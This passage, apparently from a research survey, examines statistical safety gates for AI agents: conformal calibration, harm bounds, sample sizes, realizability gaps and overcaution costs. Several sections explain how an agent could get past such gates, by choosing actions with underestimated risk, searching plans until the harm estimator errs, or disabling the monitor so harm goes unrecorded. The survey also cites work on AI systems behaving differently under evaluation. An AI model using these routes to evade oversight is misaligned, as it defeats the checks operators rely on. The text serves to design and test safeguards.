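Ray also proves that calibrating one cutoff on complete runs removes the factor for the number of steps. The method is called conformal risk control. For each of n logged runs, the designer works out whether a given cutoff would have let a harmful action through. The designer then picks the most permissive cutoff for which

(number of harmful runs + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the permitted share of harmful runs. With 99 logged runs and α at 5%, up to four of them may be harmful. If the new run is exchangeable with the logged ones, its chance of harm is at most α. To see why, imagine choosing the most permissive cutoff that keeps the harmful share of all n + 1 runs, including the new one, at or below α. The new run is equally likely to be any of them, so its chance of harm under that cutoff is at most α. The actual rule counts the new run as harmful in advance, so it never picks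 a more permissive cutoff than this.

Nineteen complete runs can be enough for a limit of 5%, however many steps they have. But the guarantee for complete runs assumes that harmful proposals are no more common than they were in the log, so it may fail when attacks become more frequent. The step-by-step guarantee holds even if every proposal in the new run is harmful, as long as the harmful proposals resemble those in the calibration set.

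Ray tested the step-by-step version on synthetic scores for 20-step runs. With limits of 1%, 5% and 20%, harm occurred in 0.98%, 4.86% and 18.2% of runs. Results were worse on real data from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out ordinary tasks while some tool results contain planted instructions. Ray had 23 judges score 132 instructions from the benchmark, 35 of them harmful. At a limit of 5% for a single decision, all 23 calibrated gates blocked everything, because half of the harmful examples were set aside for testing and too few remained for calibration.

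Calibration on old logs also assumes that the gate ends the run at its first refusal. If the agent may try something else after a refusal, a stricter cutoff could cause more harm in some runs. The argument above then no longer holds, and the designer needs runs with the gate in operation. In a test of 389 tasks, each run with and without a gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, but 5 succeeded only with it. In Ray's larger live test, with 949 runs per condition, the stricter of two gates cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 but intervened on 78% of tool calls.

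### Harm that a per-action rate hides

The share of actions that cause harm is a poor substitute for the share of runs that end in harm. Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) prove in *G-CARB* that the per-action rate can stay below any limit while most runs end in harm. Suppose half of all 20-action runs end with a data leak. A leaking run has one harmful action in 20, a rate of 5%, and the other runs have a rate of zero. A gate that only has to keep the rate at or below 5% may let every action through. The agent can lower the rate further by taking more harmless actions before each leak.

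Yu and colleagues measured this effect on AgentDojo, using 984 logged runs from each of two language models with 14 billion parameters. They calibrated a gate on the per-action rate and averaged the results over 200 random splits of the runs into calibration and test halves:

| Agent | Limit on per-action rate | Measured per-action rate | Runs with harm | Runs with harm, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
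| Qwen2.5 | 5% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 10% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 | 5% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3 | 10% | 4.4% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

The gate calibrated on single actions met its limit every time, but in three of the four settings, as many runs ended in harm as with no gate. When Yu and colleagues applied conformal risk control to complete runs with a limit of 5%, harm occurred in 3.5% of Qwen2.5 runs and 4.1% of Qwen3 runs, though the gate stopped nearly every Qwen3 run to do this. The two gates received different amounts of context, so calibrating on complete runs rather than single actions may not explain the whole difference.

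Context matters because harm can arise from a combination of actions. An agent might read a private certificate, copy one field into a note and later email the note to an outsider. A gate that checks only the email would score it as harmless. If harmful and harmless runs get the same scores, the gate has to stop both at the same rate. Suppose a quarter of runs are harmful and at most 10% of all runs may finish and cause harm. The gate can then let at most 40% of each kind finish, so it stops at least 60% of the harmless runs.

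G-CARB addresses this by tracing which earlier records a proposed action depends on and scoring only those. In a constructed test with 80 leaks and 240 similar but harmless runs, every gate stopped all the leaks. A gate given only the current action also stopped two thirds of the harmless runs, and one given the full history stopped one third, while G-CARB stopped none of them. On AgentDojo, though, randomly selecting the same number of records worked about as well, so the benefit there came from shorter context rather than from tracing dependencies.

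The guarantee covers only the harm that the designer's rules detect. In these experiments, the rules detect planted instructions that the agent carried out and exact copies of private markers in outgoing messages. A leak in different words may not count as harm, either during calibration or afterwards.

### A guarantee that holds at every moment

Conformal risk control's guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets and new runs. An operator may instead want assurance that the harm rate in a particular deployment is acceptable today and at every later date. Checking an ordinary 95% bound every day does not provide this, since each check is another chance for the bound to fail.

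*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) provides such a guarantee for a specialist language model, for example one that answers clinical questions in a hospital. A program releases an answer if its uncertainty score is at or below a cutoff, and an automatic verifier checks whether the answer is correct. The operator sets a limit α on the share of released answers that fail.

The program starts an imaginary bankroll at 1 for each of 15 possible cutoffs and bets that the answers passing that cutoff are correct. If the limit on the failure rate, α, is 5% and the bet size is 0.5, a correct answer multiplies the bankroll by 1.025 and a failed one multiplies it by 0.525. When the true failure rate is 5% or more, the bankroll cannot grow on average, so by Ville's inequality its chance of ever reaching 600 is at most 1 in 600. The program certifies a cutoff when its bankroll reaches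 600. At this bet size, that takes 260 correct answers if there are no failures. Across all 15 cutoffs, the chance of ever certifying an unsafe one is at most 2.5%. The program uses the most permissive certified cutoff and adjusts its bets to the failure rate it has seen so far.

By the theorem, with high probability, the failure rate among released answers never exceeds α by more than a margin that shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of released answers. The model may keep learning during deployment, as long as a safe cutoff never becomes unsafe. If one could, the program has to discard its certificates from time to time and certify its cutoffs again.

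The tests used 480 replayed streams of questions from eight benchmarks, 100 streams from models that were still learning, and 160 streams in deliberately unfavorable orders. The failure rate stayed within the limit in all 740. The model failed on 31.5% of medical exam questions. The program released 39.4% of its answers to these questions, and 11.4% of the released answers were wrong, against a limit of 20%. In the paper's own results, the method released nothing in 9 of the 16 unfavorable settings, although the paper claims that it never refuses to operate.

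This is harder to apply to an agent's actions than to text, because the verifier also has to check what the program withholds, and a blocked action has no outcome to check. Khosravi and Huo note that the guarantee still holds if the verifier checks only released outputs, but the program then can't loosen its cutoff. The guarantee also limits the failure rate, not the number of failures, so with α at 5%, about 500 of 10,000 released actions may fail. To limit harmful runs, the operator would have to treat each complete run as one output and use a verifier that can judge whole runs.

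### How many clean runs a rare harm requires

Suppose a designer has 1,000 calibration cases, considers 20 possible thresholds and wants 95% confidence that the chosen one is safe. CASEL's rule for this adds a Hoeffding margin to the observed harm rate:

margin = √( ln(20/0.05) / (2 · 1,000) ) = 0.055

Even if none of the 1,000 cases shows any harm, the rule can't certify a harm rate below about 5.5%. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that harm lies between 0 and 1, so it has to allow for outcomes that vary as much as possible, while rare harms vary very little. The exact zero-failure calculation, which gave 59 clean runs for a limit of 5%, takes this into account. With the 5% error shared among 20 thresholds, solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.0025 gives an upper bound of about 0.6% on the harm rate. The calculation also works for graded harm between 0 and 1, since the average harm can't exceed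 the probability that some harm occurs.

These are the numbers of clean cases needed for lower limits, again with 20 thresholds and 95% confidence:

| Harm rate to certify | Hoeffding | Exact zero-failure calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30,000 | 597 |
| 0.1% | 3 million | 5,989 |
| 0.01% | 300 million | 59,912 |

Zhang and colleagues ran into this limitation with 40,000 simulated records. The actions that ran without a check had an average harm of only 0.0048, but their rule could not certify any limit below 0.014. With 160,000 records, it could certify a limit of 0.009, and in some trials 0.008. Even the limit of 0.014 is loose for a complete run, because it permits an expected harm of 0.17 in runs of 20 actions, of which 62.3% went unchecked.

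Each run contributes only one record, because actions within a run are not independent. Certifying a long run through single actions therefore requires many runs. A 1% limit on a 500-step run means a limit of 0.002% per action, which takes about 300,000 clean records, each from a separate run. Calibrating on complete runs instead takes 597 runs.

Conformal risk control needs less data because its guarantee holds only on average. With n runs, the lowest average risk it can certify is 1/(n + 1), so certifying 0.01% takes 9,999 clean runs. Any of these methods needs at least about a million clean runs to certify a harm rate of one in a million. Those runs must involve the same agent, tools and kinds of task as the future runs, and few developers keep a system unchanged for that long.

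A designer can establish lower rates by splitting the harm into stages. For example, the database might be lost only if the agent proposes deleting a needed backup, the gate allows the deletion, and nobody makes a new copy in time. If each stage has a probability of at most 1% given the stages before it, the probability of the whole chain is at most one in a million. Showing this with 95% overall confidence takes 408 clean cases per stage, or 1,224 in total, whereas testing the whole chain directly would take about 3 million clean runs. But the cases for the later stages have to resemble what happens once the earlier safeguards have failed. A gate that stops 408 deletions written by testers may still miss the ones a capable agent would propose.

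## When does the true harm exceed the bound?

A 95% confidence bound can be too low because of random variation in the data, and δ limits the chance of that to 5%. But δ doesn't account for the chance that an assumption behind the bound is false. If one is, the true harm can exceed the bound far more than 5% of the time, and the data may give no sign of the problem.

### A hazard missing from every model

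The bounds that Bengio and colleagues prove assume realizability, which means that the true theory is on the reasoner's list and has a positive prior probability. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned note on their paper, argues that checking this assumption amounts to solving the original problem. A developer would have to show that some theory on the list describes the world well enough to predict harm. For a system that works in open-ended settings, this means showing that its world model is adequate, and a developer who could do that would hardly need the bound. The note adds that if the assumption is false, not even an approximate version of the guarantee holds. The discussion forum LessWrong automatically rejected the note under its ban on text written with language models, but the argument doesn't depend on who or what wrote it.

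Suppose three theories remain about what happens if the agent deletes the backup of the customer database. All three assume that the data are lost only if the original disk breaks before anyone makes a new copy, and they put the probability of that at 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4%. None of them includes the scheduled job that will wipe the disk. The most cautious theory gives a bound of 0.4%, so a gate with a threshold of 1% allows the deletion. If nobody makes a new copy before the wipe, the true probability of losing the data is 100%. An ensemble whose networks share an error fails in the same way.

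Part of the guarantee may still hold for the theory nearest to the truth. Bengio and colleagues remark that if the observations are independent and the true theory is not on the list, the posterior concentrates on the theories with the smallest relative entropy from the truth, meaning those that predict the observations best. If one disk in 500 has broken in the company's records, the posterior concentrates on the 0.2% theory. That theory predicts broken disks correctly but is wrong about the deletion by a factor of 500, because nothing recorded before the wipe depends on the wipe.

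If two theories are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle on either. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin when the only theories considered are that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time. Each flip multiplies or divides the odds between the theories by 1.5, so the odds never settle, and the reasoner becomes almost certain of each false theory again and again. If heads is the harmful outcome, the true probability of harm is 0.5. But after 100 flips, there is a 24% chance that the α rule, with α at 0.05, has discarded the 60% theory, which leaves a bound of 0.4.

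A designer who knows how far the nearest theory can be from the truth can still get a valid bound. If the theory's harm probability is never off by more than κ and the program never discards the theory, the highest harm probability on the list plus κ is a valid bound. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) proves a similar result for a program that learns to classify. The program keeps a larger set of candidates so that it never discards the nearest one, and the guarantee holds as long as κ is no larger than the error the user is willing to accept. *Harnessing Large Language Models to Compile Task-Relevant Context into Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) similarly widens the model's error bars by a known limit on whatever the model leaves out. The note's claim that no approximate guarantee is possible is therefore too strong. But the designer still needs a way to find κ, and in the backup example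 κ is 0.996, so the bound can't be lower than that.

A designer can also set aside some probability for "none of these". Akewar and Ranjan do this for SafeCommit. If the true world is missing from the list in at most a share β of cases, the limit on unsafe actions rises from α to α + β. Their tests with omitted worlds stayed within this limit (α is 5%):

| Cases with the true world left out | Unsafe actions | Limit (α + β) |
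|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| 5.0% | 6.2% | 10.0% |
| 10.1% | 10.1% | 15.1% |

In the simulator, however, Akewar and Ranjan chose β themselves. It can't be estimated from calibration data, which show only how the program scores worlds that somebody thought of. Akewar and Ranjan say that estimating β requires separate audits of what the program fails to propose.

In the backup example, a designer might allow a 5% probability that the correct theory is missing and assume that harm is certain in that case. The bound for the deletion then rises from 0.004 to 0.054, and the gate blocks it. But the gate would also block reading a harmless file, because every action now has a bound of at least 0.05. A useful allowance has to depend on how much damage an action could do under any theory. Deleting a backup can destroy the last copy of something, so it needs a larger allowance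 than reading a file, which can't. This judgment is also an assumption, but engineers can check it much more easily than they can confirm that a list of hazards is complete.

Realizability is easier to check in some settings than in others. Akewar and Ranjan point out that the list only has to cover differences that change whether an action is safe. With three candidate actions, each either safe or unsafe, there are only eight possible patterns, so a program could list them all and the true one would have to be among them. However, the list also includes the pattern in which every action is unsafe, and the gate can't allow anything until the evidence rules that one out. The designer therefore has to assume that the evidence is reliable instead of assuming that the list is complete. The note's argument is strongest for the open-ended settings it addresses, but it is too pessimistic for an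 agent with a few tools whose effects engineers can enumerate.

More data can make a wrong model more misleading. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) simulated systems of three components that each succeed 60% of the time, and computed a 95% lower limit on the probability that all three succeed. The limit was correct in 94% to 96% of repetitions at every sample size when the model matched how the components depend on one another. When the model could not represent that dependence, the limit was correct in 36% of repetitions with 250 missions and in 1% with 2,000, because more data narrowed the estimate around the wrong value.

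The two versions of the simulation looked identical in the statistics that the model uses, so checking those statistics could not have told them apart. In a simpler case, three components each succeed half the time and every pair looks independent, yet the chance that all three succeed can be anywhere from 0 to 25%.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio and 15 co-authors, acknowledges this limitation. Its safety argument is relative to the Bayesian posterior rather than the true world, and it does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

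### An agent that chooses among the bounds

Even if every assumption about the world is correct, bounds that are reliable for each action separately can fail more often for the action an agent chooses. Suppose an agent has 100 possible actions, each with a 95% bound, and the bounds fail independently. On average, five bounds are too low, and the chance that at least one is too low is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. An action picked at random still has a valid bound 95% of the time, but an agent that gains from risk, perhaps because the fastest way to finish its task is also the most dangerous, will tend to pick an action whose bound is too low.

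The gate makes the problem worse by removing the actions with high bounds. Suppose 90 of the 100 actions are too dangerous to allow and 10 are safe, and the gate passes a dangerous action whenever its bound fails. About 4.5 dangerous actions pass along with the 10 safe ones, so 31% of the permitted actions are dangerous. The chance that at least one dangerous action passes is 99.0%, so an agent that prefers such actions will almost always find one.

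A designer who knows the 100 actions in advance can split δ equally among them. Each bound then needs 99.95% confidence, and all of them hold together with 95% confidence. This widens the bounds only modestly. With 1,000 records per action, Hoeffding's margin grows from 0.039 for one action to 0.062 for 100 and 0.092 for a million. Collecting the records is harder, because every action needs its own 1,000. An agent that writes its own commands has no fixed list of actions to split δ among.

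With 100 separate bounds, at least one is too low 99.4% of the time, which gives the agent an opportunity to pick it. Bengio and colleagues' Proposition 4.5 and Baheri and Wei's certificates avoid this because a single δ covers every action. If their assumptions hold, these bounds can fail only when the truth falls outside the set that the program keeps, which happens at most 5% of the time. Many bounds may then be too low at once, and the agent can pick the worst of them.

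### Searching for the estimator's mistakes

A learned harm estimator usually has no known limit on its error that holds for all actions. Suppose every plan an agent considers has a true expected harm of 0.05, the estimator's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a plan passes if its estimated harm is below 0.02. Each plan has about a 0.1% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 74% if the agent tries 1,000 plans and close to 100% if it tries 10,000. The agent doesn't have to understand the estimator or intend any harm, as long as it keeps trying plans until one passes. If developers train the agent with the gate in place, it can do better than random search, because training reinforces the kinds of plan that pass.

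Bengio and colleagues leave such loopholes as an open problem and note that neural networks are vulnerable to inputs designed to fool them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* cites work from 2025 and 2026 that documents deceptive behaviour in AI systems, including an ability to detect an evaluation and behave differently during it. That work gives designers a reason to doubt that the plans an agent proposes during calibration resemble its later ones, though it doesn't establish how often an agent would defeat a harm estimator.

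A designer can limit the number of proposals per task, hide the scores from the agent, and keep the gate out of the agent's training. The designer can also calibrate on the plans that survive the agent's search instead of on typical plans. In the example above, the surviving plans have an estimated harm of 0.02 or slightly less and a true harm of 0.05, so the calibrated margin would be at least 0.03. This exceeds the threshold, so the gate would block everything. That is the correct result, because an estimator with errors this large is too inaccurate to screen so many attempts.

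*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proposes that developers train the harm predictor without rewarding it for the consequences of its answers, so that it has no stake in what the agent achieves. Some harms would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many queries, and the paper's theorem bounds the probability that training produces such a predictor by accident. This addresses the worry that the predictor might collude with the agent, but it doesn't cover scattered, unintentional errors. An agent that searches for those errors could combine them into the coordinated pattern that the theorem treats as rare.

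### What refusals do to the data

When a gate intervenes, the run may enter situations that the calibration cases don't include, as can happen when Cao and Bansal's filter makes recovery movements. Conformal margins and failure counts can then understate the harm.

A designer can limit how much a gate weakens a bound calibrated on ungated runs by having the gate intervene rarely. If a conformal bound fails on at most 5% of ungated runs, it fails on at most 5% + ε of gated runs, where ε is the total variation distance between the two distributions. Gated and ungated runs can differ only after the gate intervenes, so ε is at most the share of runs in which it does. One gate assessed in *agent-risk* intervened in 41% of episodes, so calibrating on ungated runs would guarantee only that the bound fails at most 46% of the time.

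Calibrating on runs with the gate switched on removes the mismatch, but the new margin changes what the gate refuses, which changes the runs again. A designer can avoid this loop by fixing a few complete gates in advance, testing each one in live runs and dividing δ among them. Alternatively, the designer can use a bound for the worst permitted behaviour. This bound doesn't depend on how often each situation occurs, so the gate's interventions can't invalidate it, provided that the model of the environment is also right about the new situations they lead to.

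Blocking an action also prevents engineers from observing whether it causes harm. Suppose one kind of deletion destroys data 10% of the time, and the gate always blocks it. After a year, the log contains thousands of harmless deletions and none of the dangerous kind. If engineers retrain the estimator on this log alone, it may generalise from the harmless deletions and score the dangerous kind so low that the gate lets it through. Baheri and Wei's method avoids this because it assumes the worst about any action with too few records.

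Courts have a similar gap in their data, since nobody can observe whether a defendant kept in custody would have turned up for trial. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) computes bounds on what a new decision aid would achieve. In one simulated experiment, the researchers hid the outcomes of everyone who was not released without bail, which violates the method's assumptions. The width of the bounds grew from 0.14 to 0.20, but they still contained the true value. The paper attributes this to a small bias in that simulation, so the result doesn't show that missing outcomes are harmless in general.

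Besides the gate, Akewar and Ranjan name new tools, policies, users and attack strategies as causes of changing data. They advise designers to calibrate separately for each type and severity of action, because a threshold that works for reversible file edits may be wrong for payments or for access to secrets.

### Harm that occurred and harm that was recorded

Methods that learn about harm from data depend on a record of it, such as a log entry, a complaint or a verifier's verdict. If the record is incomplete, the bound is too low. After 59 runs with no recorded harm, a designer can claim with 95% confidence that at most 5% of runs lead to recorded harm. If the monitor catches only half of all harmful runs, the limit on all harmful runs is 10%. The record also omits harm that appears after the log ends, and a designer who discounts late harm is unlikely to notice the omission.

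Bengio and colleagues describe a difficulty that more data can't resolve. They consider two theories that differ only in what the harm signal means. Under "harm occurred", the signal is 1 when harm has happened, and under "harm was recorded", it is 1 when the recording system registers harm. As long as that system works, both theories give every observation the same probability, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays the same as in the prior.

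If the recorder fails, the data favour the wrong theory. Suppose an agent destroys a database and disables the monitor, so the log shows no harm. Suppose also that the theory "harm occurred" gave this log entry a probability of 1%, and the theory "harm was recorded" gave it 99%. If the two theories started out equally probable, the odds are now 99 to 1 in favour of "harm was recorded", and after a second such event they are 9,801 to 1. A gate that relies on this theory will estimate almost no harm from any plan that begins by disabling the monitor. The agent may not need to touch the monitor, because if the harm detector is wrong only in a few unusual states, the agent can steer towards those.

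A cautious gate can still prevent the first act of tampering. If α is small enough, the α rule will very probably keep both theories as long as the recorder has worked. If tampering with the recorder is itself a harm under "harm occurred", the bound for the first such act is high and the gate refuses it.

This protection may be lost if the recorder fails undetected, even from an innocent cause such as a software bug on the monitoring server. Ville's inequality then no longer protects "harm occurred", because the argument requires the true theory to generate the data, and a broken recorder is now generating them.

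Independent records make tampering harder. If an occasional human audit finds damage that the log missed, the theory that harm is whatever the log registers becomes less plausible. However, the theory that harm is whatever the log and the audits register together still fits all the data. Adding more monitors never rules out the theory that harm is whatever all of them register together, so the designer has to give "harm occurred" a substantial prior and can't expect the data to establish it.

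### Harm without a maximum

Even if the record is perfect and the runs are independent, a useful bound can be impossible. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no finite sample gives a useful confidence bound on a mean unless something limits the possible distributions. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, applies the result to upper bounds on the mean of a nonnegative quantity, which is the case that matters for a gate.

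Suppose 1,000 runs have caused no harm. Each run could still have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage, which makes the expected harm $100,000 per run. At that level of risk, there is a 99% chance that 1,000 runs would all be harmless, so a procedure that gave a bound below $100,000 after 1,000 harmless runs would be wrong at least 99% of the time. A procedure that is valid with 95% confidence must therefore give a bound of at least $100,000. The same reasoning works for any larger amount of damage, so no finite bound is high enough.

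The theorem doesn't apply to the methods in this field because they assume in advance that harm is limited, usually to between 0 and 1 per step. This makes the bound finite but proportional to the limit. After 1,000 clean runs, the probability of harm in a run is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence. If a run can do at most $1 million of damage, the expected harm is at most about $3,000 per run. If it can do $10 billion, the expected harm is at most about $30 million. Clean runs don't show which limit is right, so the designer has to derive it from something else, such as the value of everything the agent can reach.

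A designer who bounds a probability instead of a mean doesn't need a limit on the size of the harm. The probability that a run causes more than $1 million of damage lies between 0 and 1 whatever the distribution, so a count of clean runs can bound it. But this treats a loss of $2 million and a loss of $10 billion as the same event. To distinguish them, the designer needs a separate, much lower limit on the probability of the larger loss, and correspondingly more runs.

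### A flaw in the argument itself

Every certificate depends on a chain of reasoning, and any link may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a scientific risk estimate gives only the probability of a catastrophe on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

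P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

Suppose the certified risk of harm from an action is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument behind the certificate is flawed, and a 10% chance of harm if it is. The possibility of a flaw adds 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001, to the risk, so the total is about one in a thousand. Lowering the certified risk to one in a billion would reduce this total by only about 0.1%.

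A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They note that an argument can fail in its background theory, in the model built from that theory, or in the calculation. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the model failed. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers had left out a lithium-7 reaction that supplied most of the energy. Like the disk wipe, this reaction was missing from the model, so no margin for statistical error would have covered it.

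Their main example is the safety of particle accelerators. One analysis put the risk that a collider at Brookhaven would produce a form of matter that destroys the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 0.3%, which is far higher than the estimated risk. The safety case did have a gap. It relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was still very low, at less than one in a trillion per year.

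*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same objection to an even smaller number, a physicist's estimate that the probability of the Large Hadron Collider creating a disastrous black hole was below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that such an estimate is wrong is far larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

Ord and colleagues argue that an unknown flaw in a mid-range estimate could just as well mean that the risk is lower than claimed as higher, but when the estimate is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. They also apply this argument to their own paper. In their example, a report gives a risk of one in a billion, and they correct it to one in a million. A reader who thinks there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong should still arrive at about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

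Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no certificate could be good enough. Ord and colleagues answer that a second, independent argument reduces the remaining risk. If a gate has two certificates, each with a separate 1% chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 0.01%. With the other figures unchanged, the overall risk falls from one in a thousand to about one in 90,000. This works only if the certificates are independent. If both rely on the same list of hazards and that list omits the wipe, the second certificate does not protect the database.

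## What does caution cost, and how can it be reduced?

A designer can raise the harm bound to allow for missing hazards and flawed arguments, but the gate then blocks more actions that would have done no harm, which can leave tasks undone. If stopping is harmless, a gate that always stops has a harm bound of zero, but its agent achieves nothing. A low harm rate is therefore not enough to recommend a gate. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) treats the frequency of fallbacks as a main result, to be reported alongside the collision rate. An agent that defers to a mentor, as Cohen and Hutter's does, finishes more tasks than one that simply stops, but it takes up a person's time.

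### Three sources of excess caution

Some excess caution comes from too little data. Most confidence radii shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so halving a radius takes about four times as much data. Baheri and Wei's shield on the grid would have forbidden only about half as many actions if it could have used the logged outcomes it had to discard.

Assuming the worst separately at every step adds caution that more data may not remove. In the nightly maintenance example, if the company changes the job's time every night without any pattern, the program can't learn tonight's time from earlier logs, so the bound stays at 65% however many nights they cover. The bound falls to the true 10% only if the program follows each possible time from start to finish, as a Bayesian reasoner does.

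A gate may also refuse safe actions because its description of the situation leaves out what makes an action dangerous. Suppose the description records that a file is a backup, but not whether another copy exists. Out of 100 deletions, 95 are harmless and 5 destroy the only copy, but the gate has no information to distinguish them. Even with unlimited data, the bound settles at 5%, so a gate with a threshold of 1% refuses all 100. To allow the 95 safe deletions, it needs a better description, such as one with a field that counts the copies.

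### Measuring what a description leaves out

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* measures this last problem for filters that work from a world model's latent state. The researchers sort logged steps into cells of similar latent states and similar actions. The overlap is the share of safe steps whose cell also contains an unsafe step. To accept no logged unsafe step, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse every cell that contains one. It also refuses the safe steps in those cells, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe steps it can refuse. The filter must keep refusing these cells however much data is added.

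In the experiment, a planner steers a simulated ball through a maze. A block sits at a random position, and only the camera images show where it is. If the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. The researchers compared three designs. One trains a classifier on the world model's own latent state, one adds the safety labels to the world model's training, and one trains a separate encoder on the safety labels and leaves the world model alone. They calibrated all three filters to accept a new hazardous action with a probability of at most 2%:

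| Latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision with a wall or the block. The separate encoder reduced this to 7%. The other two designs had even fewer collisions, 4% and 1%, largely because their filters stopped the ball before it got far. With the separate encoder, the filter braked at least once in 57% of episodes without reducing the number of goals reached, so a refusal need not prevent the planner from completing a task if it can try again.

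All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, but the first two accepted far more of those caused by the block. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, which makes the same action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the world model's latent state never distinguished the two scenes, while the filter with the separate encoder classified both correctly in 86% of pairs. A filter can thus be too cautious about most actions and still accept too many that pose one particular danger.

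The size of the overlap depends on the size of the cells. With half as many latent cells, the separate encoder's overlap was 52% to 54%, and with twice as many it was 37%. The overlap would be zero if every cell contained a single step, so overlaps are comparable only at the same resolution. The classifiers in the working filters can make different decisions for steps in the same cell, which is how they refused a much smaller share of safe actions than the overlap. But they add errors of their own. A classifier that read the simulator's full state, including the block's position, still refused 25.9% of safe actions.

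The choice of encoder mattered more under stricter limits. When the limit was 0.2% rather than 2%, the three filters refused 67%, 64% and 28% of safe actions. At a limit of 20%, they all refused about 4%. The results come from one maze, and the researchers calibrated the filters on random actions, so the 2% limit is not guaranteed for the actions the planner proposes.

### Adjusting caution to observed harm

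Instead of fixing the level of caution in advance, a designer can let it respond to the harm that occurs. In the method of Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, a strong agent scores its candidate actions by usefulness, and several weaker overseers score them too. One candidate is always a baseline action that the designer assumes to be harmless, such as doing nothing. An action's penalty is the total distance between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for the baseline. The program picks the action with the highest value of

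usefulness − λ · penalty

It then observes the loss, a harm signal between 0 and 1, and updates the penalty weight:

new λ = λ + η(loss − α)

Here α is the permitted average loss and η is the step size. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. The changes cancel out when one action in 20 is harmful.

The proof uses the fact that a large enough λ makes the program choose the baseline every time. Suppose this happens once λ reaches L. The baseline causes no loss, so λ never rises above L + η. Adding up the updates from a starting value λ₀ then gives

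total loss over T actions ≤ αT + (L − λ₀)/η + 1

This bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. With L at 3 and λ₀ at 0, it permits 26 harmful actions in the first 300, compared with 15 for α alone. But if the overseers score a harmful action almost the same as the baseline, L can be so large that the bound is useless for any realistic T.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote three patches for each issue. The most thorough one had a 50% chance of carrying an instruction to plant a security vulnerability, and the least thorough one was the baseline. The overseers were ten calls to a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each of which saw the patch and four random files from the project:

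| Rule | Vulnerable patches used | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| α = 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| α = 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| α = 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of vulnerable patches stayed close to the limit, but the overseers seem to have contributed little. Without the overseers, a program that used the thorough patch for a random 9% of issues and the baseline for the rest would also have a rate of 5%. It would solve about 13.5% of issues, only two or three issues fewer than the method. The limit held because the program was given feedback after each issue on whether the patch was vulnerable, not because the overseers were good at spotting vulnerabilities.

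They were more useful in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text game from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which counts ethical violations. There, the program avoided many violations without losing reward. With α at 15%, Overman and Bayati measured a violation rate of 12.7% and an average reward of 55.5. Without a penalty, the figures were 21.5% and 54.0. The baseline alone earned 35.0.

The guarantee covers the average loss but does not bound the harm from any single action. The method raises λ, and so becomes more cautious, only after a loss, and Overman and Bayati say it is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It could tune how often a coding agent's patches need review, but it could not protect the only backup of a database.

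### Gathering information without doing harm

Reducing the first kind of excess caution requires data, but a gate that blocks unfamiliar actions prevents the agent from collecting that data. Safe exploration methods start from behaviour that is already safe and extend it gradually.

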